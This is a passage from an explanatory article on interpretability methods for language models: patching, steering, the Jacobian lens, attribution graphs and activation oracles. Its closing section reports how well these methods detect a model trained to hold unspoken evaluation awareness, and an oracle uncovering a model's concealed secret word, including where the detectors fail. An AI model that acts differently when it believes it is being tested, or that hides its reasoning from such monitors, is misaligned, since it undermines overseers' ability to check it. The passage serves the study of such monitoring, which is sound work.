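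The success of these edits is weaker evidence than it first seemed that patching had found where the model stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared many layers and found that the size of the patching effect at a layer barely predicts how well an edit to that layer will work. One possible reason is that an edit only has to write a strong enough new answer into the hidden state before the model uses it, and it can do that in a layer that normally plays no part in retrieving the fact.

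Tracing a whole computation with patching also takes a lot of processing, because each component needs its own test. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) points out that patching methods are often slow, and that the approximations used to speed them up introduce errors.

### Adding a direction to test its meaning

Steering, which Paulo and colleagues tried on recurrent models, adds a direction *v* to the hidden state, multiplied by a strength α:

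$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

Researchers might get a direction for golf by averaging the hidden states on prompts about golf and subtracting the average for prompts about other sports. If the direction represents golf, adding it to a hidden state should make golf-related output more likely. In the three-word example, adding (−1.5, 1.5) to the final state changes it to (0.5, 2), which gives "golf" a probability of 79%.

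That would be weak evidence, though, because the direction might only make the word "golf" more likely. A better test is to add it at "Jordan" in a middle layer and ask where people play the sport. If the answer changes from "court" to "course", the model has used the direction to work out the answer. Nanda is less convinced by steering experiments in which the model writes a long answer, because once steering has made the model write a word, that word can influence everything after it.

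He also expects errors in a direction to matter more for steering than for reading. Removing an imperfect direction removes only part of the concept, so researchers may have to steer harder, which also adds more of the error.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues combined reading and steering. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change in a hidden state affects what the model says later. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, with one row for each number in the final state. They averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts, for each position *t* and every position *t′* from *t* onwards:

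$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

If a number in the state affects the final state at a rate of 0.8 in one prompt and 0.4 in another, the average is 0.6, so the lens keeps the effect. Rates of 0.7 and −0.7 would cancel out. The average therefore reflects what a state generally disposes the model to say, rather than its effect in one context. To read a state, the program multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's usual output step. If $J_\ell$ left the state unchanged, the result would be the logit lens.

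Including later positions helps with the Jordan prompt because "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan" but may well appear soon. Nanda notes that J-lens variants restricted to a single token scored only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured improvement comes from including later words.

The main experiment used prompts with a step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To test whether the model uses this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the hidden state:

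$$h'=h+(c_{\text{ant}}-c_{\text{spider}})\,v_{\text{spider}}+(c_{\text{spider}}-c_{\text{ant}})\,v_{\text{ant}}$$

If the state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap subtracts 2.5 from the first and adds 2.5 to the second. The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, it produced the matching new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

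Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers. If the "spider" direction just contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth. Nanda's team replicated the paper's core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts Nanda looked at. In that model, the "spider" direction may therefore contain some of the "8" direction for some prompts.

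If the direction stands for a concept, the same swap should work for different questions. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "France" direction for the "China" one on prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly visible in the lens.

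Lens directions make up only a small part of a concept's representation. For 90 two-step prompts, the researchers used average activations to build a separate direction for each unspoken step, then split it into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers prevented the concept's lens directions from changing in response.

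Some tasks don't depend on these directions. When the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while the model processed a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token across many layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification.

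### How far the workspace comparison goes

Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see many parallels but also important differences. For example, a human workspace depends on signals that circulate in loops, and a transformer has no such loops within a single pass. Nanda accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but takes no strong position on the comparison with a workspace.

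It is also unclear how much this memory holds. Gurnee and colleagues found about 25 lens directions active at once, though several can belong to one idea. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the lens to three smaller models and found between 0.7 and 2.4 words. The model with the most parameters had the smallest figure, so the paper attributes the results to the limits of the lens, not the size of the models' memory. If the lens does not detect a concept, the concept may be absent, or the model may be holding it without using it.

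*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, independent of the workspace theory, for what the lens picks up. It shows that the lens favours directions along which small changes have large, consistent effects as they pass through the network. This accounts for earlier results, but also means the lens could miss information whose effect varies with the context.

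The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how these concepts are related. The results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and some from later layers make no sense either. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens would reveal every plan a model might carry out, especially if training had made the behaviour automatic.

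### Tracing the steps to an answer

The J-lens can show that a model has computed "spider", but not the steps that led to it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw these steps as an attribution graph. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which is made of sparse features, to replace the model's feedforward neurons. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it predicts what the feedforward neurons will add to the hidden state. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the predictions for that layer and all later ones.

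With the largest replacement, an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident. Since the replacement is often wrong, they correct it for each prompt they study by adding the missing part of every layer's output as an error term. They also fix the attention weights at their values in the original run. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original, and features affect one another in a simple way:

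$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The influence of feature *s* on feature *t* is the activation of *s* multiplied by the weight between them. If a feature for "Digital" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for writing "D", it contributes 2. The sum of all such contributions to *t* determines whether it becomes active.

In one example, the model correctly completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for writing that word's first letter in the right place. These features activate others for writing "DAG", which raise that token's score. Features for being inside an acronym and for an acronym starting with "N" also contribute. The word "National" has little direct influence, perhaps because it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph doesn't explain.

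A graph describes the corrected replacement model, but the original model may reach the same output differently. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original and measured the effects on other features. The graphs predicted the relative size of these effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Changes to the two models also had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

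The team applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are among those successes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have jointly replicated and extended the work.

Fixing the attention weights causes one of the biggest gaps in these graphs. For the Jordan prompt, a graph could show information about basketball moving from "Jordan" to "of", but not why the model attended to "Jordan". For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model chose 1945.

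Inactive features can also matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. A graph shows only active features, so one for a question about Michael Jordan would leave out the suppressed ones. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". On unusual text, such as a request for malware written in scrambled letters, most of the graph may be error terms that nobody can interpret. Even after a program removes the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

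### Turning activations into sentences

A list of single words can't express a relation such as "Jordan played for Chicago", so researchers have also used language models to describe activations in sentences. The simplest way, used in Patchscopes (2024), needs no training. Researchers copy a hidden state into a different prompt. The prompt might show several words, each followed by a short description, and end with a placeholder. If they replace the placeholder's state with the one from "Jordan", the model may continue with "American basketball player".

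LatentQA instead trains a model to answer questions about activations. Each training example contains activations from some text, a question about them and the right answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider range of tasks, including classification and predicting the text around an activation, and found that each addition improved the results. In their main illustration, a model had learned to help users guess a secret word, "tree", without saying it. An activation oracle given this model's activations named both the word and the purpose of the game.

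An oracle can give a correct answer without finding it in the activations. Suppose researchers give it the state at "Jordan" and ask which sport the person plays. The oracle may recover the name "Michael Jordan" from the state and answer "basketball" from what it learned in its own training. It would give the same answer even if the model under study had never retrieved the sport. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. A secret word is a better test because it never appears in the text, although an oracle might still infer it from hints the model has already given.

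Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods that produce free text can also invent details with no basis in the activations. One alternative trains a model to describe an activation so that the original numbers can be rebuilt from the description alone. An invented detail should make the numbers harder to rebuild, but one that doesn't interfere with the rebuilding might go unnoticed.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* tried to improve the training with better conversations, text written by the model under study, and activations from several layers and tokens at once. These changes helped only partly, and the paper predicts that a better training task would bring the largest gains.

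*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether different methods could predict, from a specially trained model's activations just before a response, if the model would write a certain marker. The table gives the results on the WildChat dataset as AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random response with the marker above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5.

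| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| language model without oracle training | 0.431 |
| activation oracle | 0.562 |
| J-lens, Anthropic's way of scoring the words | 0.676 |
| J-lens, extended word list | 0.821 |

The oracle was only slightly better than guessing. The J-lens did better with much less compute, but its results depended heavily on the choice of words and on the dataset. Across four datasets, the median AUC was 0.717 with the extended word list and 0.531 with Anthropic's scoring, and on one dataset both were close to chance.
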